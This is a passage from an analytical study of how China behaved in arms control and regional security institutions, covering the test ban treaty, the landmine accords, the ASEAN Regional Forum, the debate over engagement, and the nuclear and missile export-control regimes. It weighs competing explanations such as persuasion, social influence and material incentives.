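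Gallagher argues instead that Chinese officials cooperated when they believed the other nuclear powers were moving toward China's own ideas, not because they had learned to think like Americans. A ban on all tests could look like a step toward the complete ban on nuclear weapons that China had always said it wanted. This account explains why China was willing to talk better than it explains why China gave up its own demands so late and against the advice of its army.

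*The 1996 Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (Johnson 2004), a doctoral thesis drawing on on-site observation of the talks, finds that nuclear interests largely set each government's opening position, while ideas, norms and pressure from campaigners helped bring the positions together. China's record fits this finding fairly well. Its demands protected its weapons program, and its isolation helps explain why it dropped most of those demands.

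### Landmines

China accepted limits on landmines in the same year. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which China had joined in 1982, restricts weapons that cause needless suffering or strike civilians indiscriminately. In May 1996 its members revised their protocol on mines to ban anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find, and to require mines scattered from aircraft or artillery to destroy or disable themselves after a set time. China's army could still lay other mines in fenced and marked fields. China ratified the protocol in 1998.

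China had less to lose from the landmine protocol than from the test ban. The protocol let states postpone its most expensive requirements for nine years, and China did so. The negotiations also worked by consensus, so a state that kept refusing could have denied everyone else an agreement.

Governments and campaigners who found the protocol too weak then organized a separate negotiation led by Canada. In December 1997, 122 states signed a treaty in Ottawa that banned anti-personnel mines altogether. China sent observers but refused to sign, arguing that a country with long land borders needed mines to defend itself. The United States, Russia, India and Pakistan also stayed out. From 2005 China voted for the yearly UN resolution encouraging states to join the Ottawa treaty, though the vote did not oblige it to join.

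Many of the states that signed the landmine ban at Ottawa in 1997 were developing countries in Africa and Latin America. If their disapproval had been enough to move China, it would have signed too. The two cases differed in the positions of the other great powers. In 1996 all four of China's fellow nuclear powers had stopped testing and supported the test ban, so China would have been alone among them in holding out. In 1997 the United States and Russia also refused to sign the landmine ban. Approval from developing countries may have mattered to China, but it seems to have counted for much more when the great powers were on the same side.

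The contrast is hard to explain by how much China had to give up. The protocol required little and the Ottawa treaty required giving up a whole class of weapon, but China also accepted the test ban, which was probably a greater sacrifice than giving up mines. The difference in forum is harder to rule out as an explanation. China could have blocked the test ban in Geneva by refusing to agree, whereas Canada and its partners could finish the Ottawa treaty without China, so refusing to join did less damage and drew less blame. Two treaties are too few to establish whether China was responding to the group of states it was in or to the blame it would have received.

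### Nearly thirty years of unfinished business

China and the United States have both signed the test ban treaty but never ratified it. The US Senate voted against ratification in 1999. The CTBTO (2026), the organization that runs the treaty's monitoring network, counts 187 signatories and 178 ratifications, but the treaty still lacks ratification by nine of the 44 states it needs to take effect. Russia is one of the nine because it withdrew its ratification in 2023. Until all nine ratify, nobody can demand an on-site inspection, so the voting rule China fought for has never been used.

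China presents its record as one of restraint. *Holding the line* (2026), a China Daily commentary, marked the moratorium's thirtieth anniversary by repeating that the moratorium had answered the demands of states without nuclear weapons. By then the United States had accused China of breaking it. Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February 2026 that China had carried out a nuclear test on 22 June 2020 and had prepared for others with yields of hundreds of tons. China's ambassador called the accusation "completely groundless".

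The evidence that China conducted a nuclear test at Lop Nur in 2020 is thin. American officials pointed to a magnitude 2.75 tremor nearby, and one said there was "very little possibility" that it was anything but an explosion. Independent experts did not immediately agree, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). The CTBTO's sensors recorded two tiny events twelve seconds apart. The network can identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these were far smaller, so the organization could not tell what caused them. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive for or against the claim.

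American officials say China hid the test by setting off the device in a large underground cavity, which muffles the shock. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick 2026) describes an experiment with ordinary explosives that may help the United States recognize this technique in future cases, but the experiment cannot settle what happened in 2020.

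China's arsenal has grown very quickly in the meantime. The Pentagon put it in the low 200s of warheads in 2020. Kristensen and Korda (2026), in *World nuclear forces*, estimate about 600 in January 2025 and 620 a year later, and believe that China now has more launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles than either the United States or Russia. The Pentagon expects more than 1,000 warheads by 2030. To reach that figure, China would have to add roughly 80 to 95 a year, several times what it appears to have added in 2025, so the forecast is far from certain. Even with 1,000, China would have far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia.

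None of this breaks the test ban, which limits explosions but not the number of warheads. China can build many more warheads of the types it successfully tested before 1996, but new types are harder. Kristensen and colleagues think a significantly different design would probably require new tests, though China could make some progress with computer simulations, very small experiments and simpler variants of existing warheads. The treaty has therefore proved less restrictive than the scientists feared in the 1990s, at least for a government that mainly wants more of its existing warheads.

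China has moved very little on limits to the arsenal itself. It held its first arms control consultations of this period with the United States in November 2023, then suspended them the next year over American arms sales to Taiwan. The Wire China's *Why China's nuclear ambitions are worrying the world* quotes China as saying that it "never has and never will engage in any nuclear arms race". *Keeping Pace with the Times* (Wu 2025) describes a Chinese tradition of putting military capability ahead of reassuring others and keeping a high level of secrecy. The last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026, so China can no longer point to a working process it might later join.

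The *Wall Street Journal*, quoted in Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026), reported in September 2026 that the US and Chinese governments had been quietly discussing China's arsenal and the suspected tests. The following month, Atwood and Winkie (2026), in *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits amid concerns about a new arms race*, reported that the Trump administration was pressing for each side to visit the other's nuclear sites. Such visits could build confidence without limiting the number of warheads.

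### Does keeping a promise show a change of preferences?

China no longer needs Japanese loans, as it did when it signed the test ban in 1996, and is no longer trying to recover from the isolation of 1989. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and relations with the United States have become much worse, but China has still announced no test. Loans and diplomatic recovery may have influenced its decision to sign, but they cannot explain why the moratorium continues.

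Self-interest can also explain why China has refrained from nuclear testing. The United States has not carried out a nuclear explosion since 1992, and a Chinese test would give it an excuse to start again. This would be enough to deter even a government that would rather cheat a trusting partner, as long as it expected others to notice the test. *Powerful nuclear norms trump tinkering with treaties*, published in The Strategist, credits the moral authority of the rule against testing for restraint by states not yet bound by a treaty. This may be right about China, but its visible restraint would look the same under either explanation.

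China's failure to ratify the test ban does not help show whether it values mutual restraint above successful cheating. A state that does would still want the United States to commit first, and so would a state looking for an excuse not to ratify.

The alleged explosion of 2020 would be the most informative case, because China would have had something to learn from a test and little chance of being caught. Ford (2026), in *US Claims of Secret Nuclear Testing & Implications*, quotes DiNanno as saying that the Chinese army concealed its tests because it knew they violated China's commitments. If so, China still feared disapproval but had never accepted the rule, which is what social influence without persuasion would produce in a state that expected to go undetected. If the accusation is false, China's record is consistent with a real change of preferences, but also with a program that could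 get what it needed from simulations.

The growth of China's arsenal suggests that its arms control specialists never gained much say over overall nuclear strategy. Zhao (2026), in *The Bomb is Back*, calls Chinese nuclear restraint a myth. According to Semafor's summary of the essay, *China's nuclear thinking has shifted*, the build-up came largely from a belief that Chinese weakness was inviting American assertiveness, and many senior officials and experts do not know the government's nuclear strategy. The Foreign Ministry prevailed on testing in 1996, but its diplomats cannot influence warhead numbers if nobody consults them.

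## China in the ASEAN Regional Forum from 1994

In July 1994, foreign ministers from across the Asia-Pacific met in Bangkok for the first ASEAN Regional Forum. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) had created it for discussing security, and the region had no other forum for that. China attended from the start, although its officials distrusted such meetings. In a chapter of *International Relations Theory and the Asia-Pacific*, edited by Ikenberry and Mastanduno (2003), Johnston uses the forum to study persuasion. It is a better case for this than the test ban talks because it involved no treaty and offered no rewards.

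### Terms of entry

China did not have to reform anything to take part. The founders wanted skeptical governments in the forum because a state left out might have worked against it. They also adopted principles that such governments liked: no interference in a member's internal affairs, respect for its territory, and its right to choose its own social system. A Canadian diplomat told Johnston that China took part only because the forum promised to move slowly.

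ASEAN's 1995 concept paper set out three stages for the Forum. Members would first build confidence, for example by sharing more information about their armed forces, then develop ways to prevent disputes, and finally develop ways to resolve conflicts. China and other cautious members objected to the last stage, and according to *Does the ARF Build Confidence?* (2015), they got "conflict-resolution mechanisms" weakened to "elaboration of approaches to conflicts".

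Ministers also agreed in 1995 to decide everything by consensus. The chair consults the members and declares what they agree on, and a lone opponent hesitates to contradict the chair. Johnston thinks this puts more pressure on a stubborn state than voting would. A state seems to be wrecking the forum if it blocks a consensus, whereas it could lose a vote and still have taken a stand. The rule also helped Chinese diplomats at home, since their critics had no lost votes to point to.

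Members discussed the most sensitive subjects in parallel meetings of scholars and officials, with the officials attending in a "personal capacity". Chinese officials openly called this a fiction but went along with it. Through these meetings, a proposal that would have caused offense coming from one government could reach the ministers without that government's name on it.

The forum's doctrine, which diplomats call common security, holds that a country gains more security by reassuring its neighbors than by outarming them. The stated aim was to turn this idea into "habits of cooperation", and diplomats spoke of raising China's "comfort level". Not everyone in ASEAN believed this would change what China wanted.

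China was new to this kind of diplomacy, but it helped set the forum's pace and wording from the beginning, so some of its later comfort in the forum may have come from having shaped the rules.

### What China said and what it did

Before 1994, Chinese writing on regional security, including material meant only for officials, treated multilateral bodies as largely irrelevant. Chinese authors expected the United States or Japan to dominate these bodies and feared that China's neighbors would use them to band together over disputes that China preferred to handle with each country separately. Within four years, China's foreign minister was promoting a version of common security.

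| Date | What Chinese officials said | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | Foreign Minister Qian Qichen spoke of equality and peaceful coexistence between sovereign states | Joined, but opposed working groups between the annual meetings |
| 1995 | Objected to the term "working groups" and to giving them an unlimited term | Accepted three such groups for a year, and let the forum discuss the South China Sea |
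| 1996 | In November, the former ambassador Shi Chunlai used the term "common security" in a paper | In July, offered to co-chair the group on confidence-building |
| 1997 | Officials introduced "mutual security" in January, and Qian endorsed it in December | Co-chaired the group's March meeting in Beijing with the Philippines |
| 1998 | A study for the Foreign Ministry recommended more activity in the forum | Published a fuller account of its defense policy |
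| 2000–2001 | Insisted on sovereignty and the consent of all parties | Helped to draft principles for preventing disputes |

One Chinese participant said mutual security meant that you are secure only if your neighbor is. Advocates of the concept pointed to a treaty China signed in April 1996 with Russia, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan. The treaty limited military exercises near their borders and provided for observers. When Moscow first proposed such measures, it used terms from European agreements, and the Chinese negotiators were not sure what they meant. By the end of 1997, Chinese state radio was attacking the maxim that whoever wants peace should prepare for war.

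In the 1998 study, a specialist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the ministry that neighbors worried about China's rise partly because of China's own behavior, and that China had to show that it basically accepted the existing order. The ministry wanted better arguments to use within the government, particularly with the army.

Johnston's tests of persuasion require attitudes to change before conduct does. The record fits this poorly, because China accepted the working groups in 1995 and offered to co-chair one in July 1996, but the new language appeared only that November. Officials may well have changed their minds some time before they said so in public, but then the documents cannot establish the order. It is just as possible that diplomats first agreed to take part and then looked for a theory to justify it.

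A Chinese analyst who worked on forum policy said that before joining, China did not know what its interests were on many regional security questions because it had never had to study them. This gave Johnston another reason to be cautious about saying that the forum "changed" Chinese views. If the analyst was right, the forum helped officials form views on questions where they had none, which is easier than changing views people already hold.

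### Eight or ten officials

China's Foreign Ministry assigned the ASEAN Regional Forum to one division of its Asia Department, which had perhaps eight or ten overworked officers. Only a couple of them prepared for the meetings. Some analysts at government research institutes shared their outlook, but the whole group was tiny compared with the rest of the government.

Foreign diplomats saw these officers become more relaxed over the years and more willing to join unscripted discussions. More than one diplomat believed the officers hoped to gradually tie China to regional institutions until its leaders could not easily break away.

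Delegations from other countries sometimes suggested modeling the forum on the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe, which monitored military activity and dealt with human rights. According to a Canadian official, Chinese delegates apparently left these suggestions out of their reports to Beijing, where they would have alarmed the forum's critics. Other Canadian diplomats said Chinese colleagues helped them word proposals so that Beijing would accept them.

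The effort Chinese diplomats put into the forum suggests that they thought it useful. But the evidence comes from foreigners who could only infer what the delegates were reporting home, and ambition could explain the effort as well as conviction could. The forum gave the Asia Department a subject of its own, which it was soon defending against the ministry's arms control department. In January 1998 the Asia Department set up a separate division for the forum.

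### Payments, deception and the American alliances

Johnston considers four other explanations for China's behavior. He quickly dismisses one, that somebody rewarded or threatened China. The forum had no means of doing so, he knew of no government that had tried, and the United States, which had the most to offer, was unsure whether the forum was worth much.

That is convincing for the forum's routine business, but less so for the South China Sea. In February 1995, China built a small naval post on Mischief Reef, which the Philippines also claims. That August, it let the forum discuss the sea's disputes and announced that it would settle its own according to the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea. Johnston accepts that China's image among the ASEAN countries was critical here. Acting to improve one's image is a response to social influence, not persuasion. China also had a material reason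 to care what its neighbors thought, because it wanted to trade with them.

Many American officials suspected that China talked about mutual security to draw attention away from its rising military spending and provocative exercises. Up to 2001, though, China mostly grew more comfortable as the forum's subjects became more sensitive, which by Johnston's test counts against deception. But China resisted where it had most to lose, working to keep Taiwan and its own territorial disputes out of any plan for preventing conflict. A state practicing deception would also have resisted on these issues while giving way on everything else.

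China may instead have wanted to weaken America's alliances in Asia. At the 1997 meeting in Beijing, its delegates insisted on discussing observers at joint military exercises. The United States and its allies held such exercises and China did not, so the proposal would have required nothing of China. Johnston answers that the army wrote this proposal and had begun its campaign on exercises before anyone spoke of mutual security. The ministry's chief official for the forum had privately been willing to drop the item, but army officers were observing the meeting. The strongest advocates of mutual security were diplomats and relatively pro-American analysts, some of whom thought the US alliance with Japan usefully restrained Japan.

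Ambrosetti thinks Johnston struggles to rule this explanation out, and the timing supports that doubt. The United States and Japan agreed on closer military cooperation in September 1997, and Qian endorsed mutual security that December. Johnston shows fairly well who developed the idea, but not why leaders adopted it. The diplomats could have sincerely believed in mutual security while their leaders adopted it as a respectable argument against American alliances. Johnston himself reports that hardliners later used it in this way.

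### Did China only learn that the forum was harmless?

The objection Johnston takes most seriously is that reassuring information changed China's conduct but not its preferences. On this view, Chinese officials arrived expecting the forum to be a trap and learned over several years that it wasn't.

His first reply concerns reputation, which might have given China a reason to cooperate even if China itself had not changed. No government was offering China trade or anything else in return for good behavior in the forum, so a reputation for cooperation would have earned it nothing definite. One could still claim that China expected an unspecified benefit from an unspecified country later, but no evidence could disprove that.

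His main reply is that the forum's growing agenda would have alarmed officials whose preferences had not changed. In 1994, the forum was a one-day meeting with no working groups, and even a suspicious official could have found it harmless. By 2001, it had discussed the South China Sea, encouraged members to publish their defense policies and begun to consider how outsiders might mediate disputes. Canada and Australia, which wanted a stronger forum, pushed for much of this. China's forum specialists were not alarmed, even though they expected colleagues with more traditional views to find the same developments threatening.

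This reply holds only if a longer agenda meant a greater risk for China, and it may not have. The confidence-building measures were voluntary. When members presented their defense papers in January 1996, the rules did not let the others comment on them. China had got the wording on conflict resolution changed in 1995, and it got more language on sovereignty into the draft on preventing disputes in 2000. By then it had several years of evidence that it could slow down or dilute whatever it disliked. It could therefore have agreed to discuss almost any topic while still wanting what it had wanted in 1994.

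The disagreement between diplomats and soldiers is better evidence of persuasion, though it would be stronger if both groups had known the same facts. The diplomats had spent years in the meetings, while the army had little part in forum policy at first. People may fear an institution less simply because they know more about it. To separate the effects of persuasion and knowledge, a researcher would need to compare diplomats with soldiers who had attended as many meetings, or with officials who had read full reports of the meetings but never gone. Johnston's chapter contains neither comparison.

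Even a good comparison could hardly have shown that China's preferences changed, because the forum required so little that China rarely had anything to gain by cheating. These low demands probably also made the forum a comfortable place for participants to change their minds.

The forum probably persuaded a few Chinese officials that regional security talks were good for China. This is the simplest explanation for why they defended the forum against critics at home. The evidence that they came to value restraint for its own sake is much weaker.

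### The step from officials to policy

Johnston does not describe how the persuaded officials dealt with everyone else in the government, because he would need to know far more about China's secretive policy process to do so. He also stresses that he is not claiming that the forum persuaded "the state called China".

He suggests instead that the new language might have influenced people who did not believe it. It could embarrass a government whose actions contradicted it and make once-forbidden policies respectable. China's leaders had to revise Mao's doctrine that war was inevitable before they could join the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund in the early 1980s, because opponents could otherwise have cited Mao against them. The more often officials spoke of mutual security, the harder it might become for anyone to propose a policy that plainly violated it.

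These predictions are reasonable, and events in the South China Sea have since tested them. Some of the officials involved believed the forum had made China less likely to use force there, because China now had more diplomatic options.

### Three decades of building confidence

The forum has hardly moved beyond its first stage. The second stage is preventive diplomacy, an idea the forum borrowed from a 1992 report by the UN Secretary-General, Boutros Boutros-Ghali. *Diplomacy to Prevent What?* (2015) recounts that the report defined preventive diplomacy as action to stop disputes from arising, escalating or spreading. The ASEAN Regional Forum's *2001 ARF Concept and Principles of Preventive Diplomacy* (2001) repeated that members would proceed by consensus and at a pace comfortable to all. A later paper by the ASEAN Regional Forum (2013) still proposed a gradual approach to preventive diplomacy,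 which it divided into further stages.

Pacific Forum (2019) considers the forum a success by most standards, because it has built some confidence among very different countries and would be hard to create today. But the forum falls far short of the standard set by its own 1995 paper. Other countries besides China also slowed its progress. Vietnam and India, like China, defended sovereignty in the drafts on preventing disputes, and South Korea did not want ASEAN involved in Northeast Asia.

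China still takes part in the forum after thirty years. ASEAN (2026) records that every participant was represented at the forum's Manila meeting on 23 July 2026, and its statement still called the forum the leading ASEAN-led venue for political and security dialogue. The ministers adopted a plan for the next ten years. VOV reports in *ASEAN Regional Forum adopts Manila Plan of Action for 2026–2036* (2026) that Vietnam's foreign minister urged the forum to stop merely reacting to events, much as reformers had in the 1990s.

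Attendance may no longer be strong evidence that a state believes in the forum. The Asan Forum's *ASEAN-led Multilateralism and Regional Order* argues that the great powers now use the region's institutions to compete with one another, and that their support for these institutions may be largely tactical.

### The South China Sea since 2009

In May 2009, China sent the United Nations a map on which nine dashes enclosed most of the South China Sea. It took control of Scarborough Shoal from the Philippines in 2012. From late 2013 it built artificial islands on seven reefs and put runways on three, including Mischief Reef, where the small post of 1995 became a large military base.

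The Philippines began a case against China in 2013 under the Convention on the Law of the Sea, the treaty China had told the forum it would follow. On 12 July 2016 the tribunal ruled that China had no legal basis for claiming historic rights to the resources inside the nine-dash line, and that Mischief Reef lay within the Philippines' exclusive economic zone. China said the tribunal had no power to hear the case, refused to take part, and declared the ruling void.

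Johnston counted the 1995 promise among the signs of China's growing comfort. He also reported that Chinese decision-makers knew at the time that the convention would probably require them to give up some territory. China did not keep the promise when the convention led to a specific result it did not want.

China's behavior at sea has not softened since. In August 2025, a Chinese navy ship and a Chinese coast guard ship collided while chasing a Philippine patrol vessel near Scarborough Shoal, and the next month China announced a nature reserve there. GMA News' *ASEAN leaders renew call for 'self-restraint' in South China Sea* (2026) reported that ASEAN's leaders had again asked for restraint. That July, RANE's *ASEAN Meetings Make Little Headway on Pressing Energy and Security Issues* (2026) described tensions as newly intensifying and found that the foreign ministers had agreed on no immediate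 collective action. China and ASEAN promised in 2002 to work toward a code of conduct for the South China Sea, and in July 2026 China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs said all sides hoped to conclude it within the year.

China has shown some restraint. It has not fought a naval battle over the islands since 1988, when its forces killed 64 Vietnamese at Johnson South Reef, and it mostly relies on coast guard ships, water cannon and ramming. The forum may explain a little of this restraint. But the United States has a defense treaty with the Philippines, and the risk of fighting America would restrain China even if it had never accepted the idea of mutual security.

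Two large changes could have outweighed whatever the forum achieved. China's navy and coast guard are far stronger than they were in the 1990s, when Chinese analysts thought the country could not take the islands by force. Xi Jinping, who came to power in 2012, has also pursued the claims more assertively. Both changes suggest that China's earlier moderation depended a good deal on its weakness, though neither shows that the diplomats of the 1990s were insincere. The forum's effect on a few officials in the Asia Department was too weak to counter these pressures once the leadership cared strongly about the outcome and had other agencies to carry out its wishes.

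### Did engagement with China fail?

The forum was a small part of the policy of engagement, under which the United States and others traded with China and brought it into international institutions. In a 2018 *Foreign Affairs* essay, *The China Reckoning*, the former American officials Kurt Campbell and Ely Ratner argued that this policy had disappointed its makers. Engagement's supporters had expected China to become steadily more open, they wrote, but neither diplomacy nor trade had brought this about. Campbell and Ratner later helped run the Biden administration's policy toward China.

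In *The Failures of the 'Failure of Engagement' with China*, Johnston (2019) replied that critics were judging the policy against promises American officials had not made. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright, for example, told the Senate in 1997 that political progress in China would be gradual at best and was "by no means inevitable". Officials did expect trade to make Chinese society more liberal, and Johnston cites surveys in which educated young city-dwellers and people with foreign contacts hold more liberal views on average. But officials thought that changing the political system would also take outside pressure, and Washington applied little.

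Johnston is right about most of the officials, but President Clinton is a harder case. Early in 1997, Clinton compared the growth of liberty in China to the fall of the Berlin Wall and said, "I just think it's inevitable." Johnston reads this as a forecast only of popular pressure on the government, but listeners could reasonably have taken it as a forecast of democracy too.

Johnston judges the results of engagement against a list Clinton gave in October 1997 of the arrangements it should draw China into. He argues that by 2019 China had become more supportive in five of the six areas.

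| Area on Clinton's list | Johnston's judgment in 2019 |
|---|---|
| Security partnerships | More supportive |
| Open trade | More open than in 1997, with serious barriers remaining |
| Arms control | More supportive of the agreements it had joined |
| Action against terrorism, crime and drugs | More committed, at least on terrorism |
| The environment | More committed to dealing with greenhouse gases |
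| Human rights | No essential change in political and civil rights, and much worse in some respects under Xi |

Using Clinton's 1997 list is sensible because it stops Johnston from choosing the measures that suit him. But the list did not include the law of the sea, so the score does not reflect China's actions in the South China Sea, where Johnston concedes it is an obvious outlier. He accuses critics of weighting China's actions arbitrarily, but he also chooses weights by counting each area equally, and a neighbor of China might reasonably care more about artificial islands than about tariffs.

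The evidence on trade is also mixed. Chinese tariffs fell sharply after the country joined the World Trade Organization. In services, however, barriers rose in ten of 22 sectors between 2014 and 2018 and fell in eight. Most of the increases were small, and the average level of barriers fell slightly.

Johnston says only that engagement was "associated with" these improvements. Most of them had strong material causes. China lowered tariffs to join a trade organization that offered access to foreign markets, a case of conditionality, and the hope that trade would liberalize Chinese society depended on new economic interests. The policy as a whole could therefore have succeeded without socializing anyone, or failed even if the forum's diplomats were sincerely persuaded.

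MacroPolo (2019) studied public sources from the Clinton years and found that engagement with China had successes, even if it did not make China a full partner. Aaron Friedberg's book *Getting China Wrong* blames the policy's failure on Washington underestimating the Communist Party. The National Interest's *Engagement With China Has Not Failed* answers that the policy just hasn't succeeded yet, which is hard to refute without a deadline for success.

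The dispute depends on what would have happened without engagement. Critics believe that the United States would have started to contain China two decades earlier and would now be safer. Johnston thinks it at least as likely that the United States would have faced a nuclear-armed China that was poorer but more hostile, outside the main institutions, and more willing to help Iran and North Korea build nuclear weapons.

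In the early 1990s the Clinton administration briefly made China's trade privileges depend on progress in human rights, but dropped the condition when there was none. A reply to Campbell and Ratner, in documents released by the American privacy group EPIC (2020), attributes the failure to Washington, where the policy set American interests against each other and started a dispute within the government. China had good reason to doubt that the United States would carry out its threat.

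## China and the nuclear and missile export-control groups

In 2004 China sought to join two groups of countries that restrict dangerous exports. The Nuclear Suppliers Group admitted it in May. The Missile Technology Control Regime declined to admit it in October, and China is still not a member. China had belonged since 1992 to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required much less of it.

### Three sets of rules

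The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 recognizes as nuclear powers the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967, including China, which first tested one in 1964. The five must pursue disarmament and must not help anyone else build nuclear weapons. All other members give up such weapons entirely. A member may sell nuclear equipment to a country outside the five only under safeguards, in which inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that the buyer uses it peacefully.

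The Nuclear Suppliers Group is stricter than the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Since 1992 its members have agreed not to supply any country outside the five recognized nuclear-weapon states unless that country opens all its nuclear facilities to IAEA inspection, not just the one receiving the goods. Pakistan keeps its weapons program closed to inspectors. A member that builds a reactor there under IAEA safeguards therefore complies with the treaty but breaks the group's rule, unless every member agrees to an exception.

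Seven industrial countries, including the United States and Japan, founded the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Its members follow the same guidelines and list of controlled items. They are most reluctant to export missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for at least 300 kilometers. The regime and the nuclear export-control group are both voluntary and admit new members by consensus.

### Sales, sanctions and promises

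China's record was poor when it began to face these rules. *China and Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction and Missiles* (Kan 2015), a report for the US Congress, repeats a claim by Abdul Qadeer Khan, who once headed Pakistan's nuclear weapons program. Khan said that in 1982 China gave Pakistan enough weapons-grade uranium for two bombs and the blueprint of a bomb China had already tested, in return for uranium-enrichment technology.

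China did not have to reform its exports to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty. *Rebuilding Bilateral Consensus* (Medeiros 2001) attributes its decision mainly to two changes abroad. The superpowers had begun to cut their arsenals, which weakened China's old objection to the treaty and helped win over its military, and developing countries had largely stopped calling the treaty unfair. *Assessing Chinese Nonproliferation Policy* (Yuan 2002) adds that China was embarrassed by news that it had sold Algeria a reactor, and that France had announced it would join, which left China as the only recognized nuclear power outside the treaty. Neither account mentions an American payment, so this looks like social influence, much as the test ban did four years later.

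China issued no regulations on nuclear exports for five years after joining the treaty. During that time, a Chinese company sold Pakistan about 5,000 ring magnets, which are parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium. China issued the rules during negotiations with the United States.

| Years | What the United States did | What China did |
|---|---|---|
| 1984–1985 | Signed a nuclear cooperation agreement, which Congress approved with conditions | Joined the IAEA and promised to export only under safeguards |
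| 1991–1992 | Imposed sanctions over missile exports, then lifted them | Promised to follow the missile guidelines, then delivered 34 M-11 missiles to Pakistan |
| 1993–1994 | Imposed sanctions on the aerospace ministry, then waived them | Repeated the promise and agreed to stop exporting missiles above the range and payload limits |
| 1996 | Considered sanctions over aid to Pakistan's nuclear program | Promised not to help nuclear facilities closed to inspectors |
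| 1997–1998 | Held two summits and put the 1985 agreement into effect | Issued nuclear export rules and promised to start no new nuclear projects with Iran |
| 2000 | Waived sanctions over the M-11 missiles and agreed to process satellite export licenses again | Promised to write missile export rules |
| 2001–2002 | Imposed sanctions over missile parts for Pakistan, then held a summit | Published the missile rules |

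China issued several of its export-control regulations shortly before summits with the United States. It issued nuclear rules seven weeks before the October 1997 summit, and rules on dual-use nuclear goods, which have both civilian and military uses, less than two weeks before the June 1998 summit. It published missile rules two months before the October 2002 summit and rules on biological exports eleven days before it. Kan concludes that China treated nonproliferation more as part of its relations with Washington than as a commitment to international standards. Medeiros is more favorable to China but also describes many of the nuclear steps as an exchange for American nuclear trade.

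The treaty still mattered to the bargaining. Because China was already a member when American officials objected to the magnets, they could ask it to clarify an existing obligation, which it did in May 1996. But China's promise about Iran went further than the treaty required, so it is very unlikely to have resulted from membership.

China also made promises that it did not keep. It delivered the M-11s in November 1992, eight months after Washington lifted the sanctions. Kan thinks China had probably planned the delivery before the United States agreed that September to sell 150 fighter aircraft to Taiwan, although it looked like retaliation for the sale. American officials took until 2000 to determine that China had transferred complete missiles, and then waived the penalty in exchange for another promise. A Chinese company reportedly sent twelve shipments of missile components to Pakistan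 in the first months of 2001.

By Yuan's account, China moved in these years from selling whole missile systems to selling parts and dual-use technology, and it sold to fewer countries. Restraint would explain this, but so would buyers learning to build their own missiles, since they would then mostly need components and advice. Yuan finds the effect of sanctions inconclusive and concludes only that penalties and rewards together had some influence.

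### Two applications with different results

China applied to the Nuclear Suppliers Group on 26 January 2004. Its control list had matched the group's since 1997, so on paper it already qualified. Its conduct was more doubtful, because on 5 May it signed a contract to build a second reactor at Chashma in Pakistan. The group's rules would have forbidden the contract three weeks later, when China was a member, but they exempt contracts signed before a country joins.

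At a hearing in the House of Representatives on 18 May, Assistant Secretary of State John Wolf acknowledged that the Bush administration had not seen this contract. China also had not supplied all the information Washington had requested about other projects that China wanted to exempt. After a heated internal argument, the administration backed China anyway, hoping that the other members would influence its exports. The group admitted China on 28 May. This was low-bar entry in terms of conduct, although China had met the standard for written rules.

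China also had a commercial reason to join. Zaborsky reports in *Does China Belong in the Missile Technology Control Regime?* that China planned to spend up to $35 billion on thirty reactors over the next decade, and that American officials made clear that nuclear trade would depend partly on its membership. Any good conduct after admission might therefore have been due to the trade.

The missile regime's Polish chairman, whose term ended in September 2003, invited China to take part. Kerr and Boese report in *China Seeks to Join Nuclear, Missile Control Groups* that membership talks began in February 2004. According to DIIS, a Danish research institute, the members' representatives were largely satisfied with China's control lists but less satisfied with its enforcement. Shortly before the members met in Seoul in October 2004, the United States imposed sanctions on eight Chinese companies,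 one of them specifically for spreading missile technology. The members could not agree to admit China. "They're not there yet," an American official explained in Arms Control Today's *Missile Regime Puts Off China* (2004).

Ten other applicants also failed that year, including Romania and Slovenia, so the regime may have been reluctant to expand at all. But Zaborsky writes that it had earlier admitted countries that did not fully share the founders' views, and that admission had become a matter of political and commercial bargaining.

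Zaborsky wanted the regime to accept China. He argued that membership would make China's missile trade more visible. Most of the Chinese firms under American sanctions did no business with American partners and so had little to lose, but he thought joint space projects would change that. Opponents feared that China would gain intelligence and a veto, and would escape some American sanctions. Zaborsky himself expected China to look for loopholes if the rules threatened a lucrative deal.

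### Reactors for Pakistan

People who were present when China joined the Nuclear Suppliers Group told Hibbs (2011, *Moving Forward on China, Pakistan, and the NSG*) that China had listed its remaining obligations to Pakistan under an old trade agreement and had said it would sell no power reactors beyond the first two at Chashma. In October 2008, China agreed to build two more.

The United States said that China would need the group's permission and decided to vote against granting it. China did not ask for permission, and at the group's 2010 meeting its officials gave only vague assurances that all its exports would follow the guidelines. That September, the Foreign Ministry said the new reactors were "based on" a 2003 agreement with Pakistan. World Politics Review's *China and Pakistan Renew Atomic Friendship* traces the same argument to a 1985 accord. The Arms Control Association, an American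 research group quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *Supply of nuclear reactors to Pakistan under NSG norms*, replied that the exemption was widely understood to cover only the two reactors China had sold before it joined.

The argument became harder to believe as the sales continued. China built two reactors at Karachi, the first exports of a new design called the Hualong One, and in June 2023 it signed a $4.8 billion deal for another Hualong One, the fifth reactor at Chashma. China had not yet designed the Hualong One in 2003, so an agreement from that year can hardly have been a contract for one. World Nuclear News' *Dome installed at Pakistan's Chashma unit 5* (2026) reports that Pakistan's prime minister attended a ceremony there on 10 November 2026, when builders lifted the inner dome into place, and that the reactor should start generating power in 2030. It will be the fifth reactor that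 China has supplied beyond the two it told the group about.

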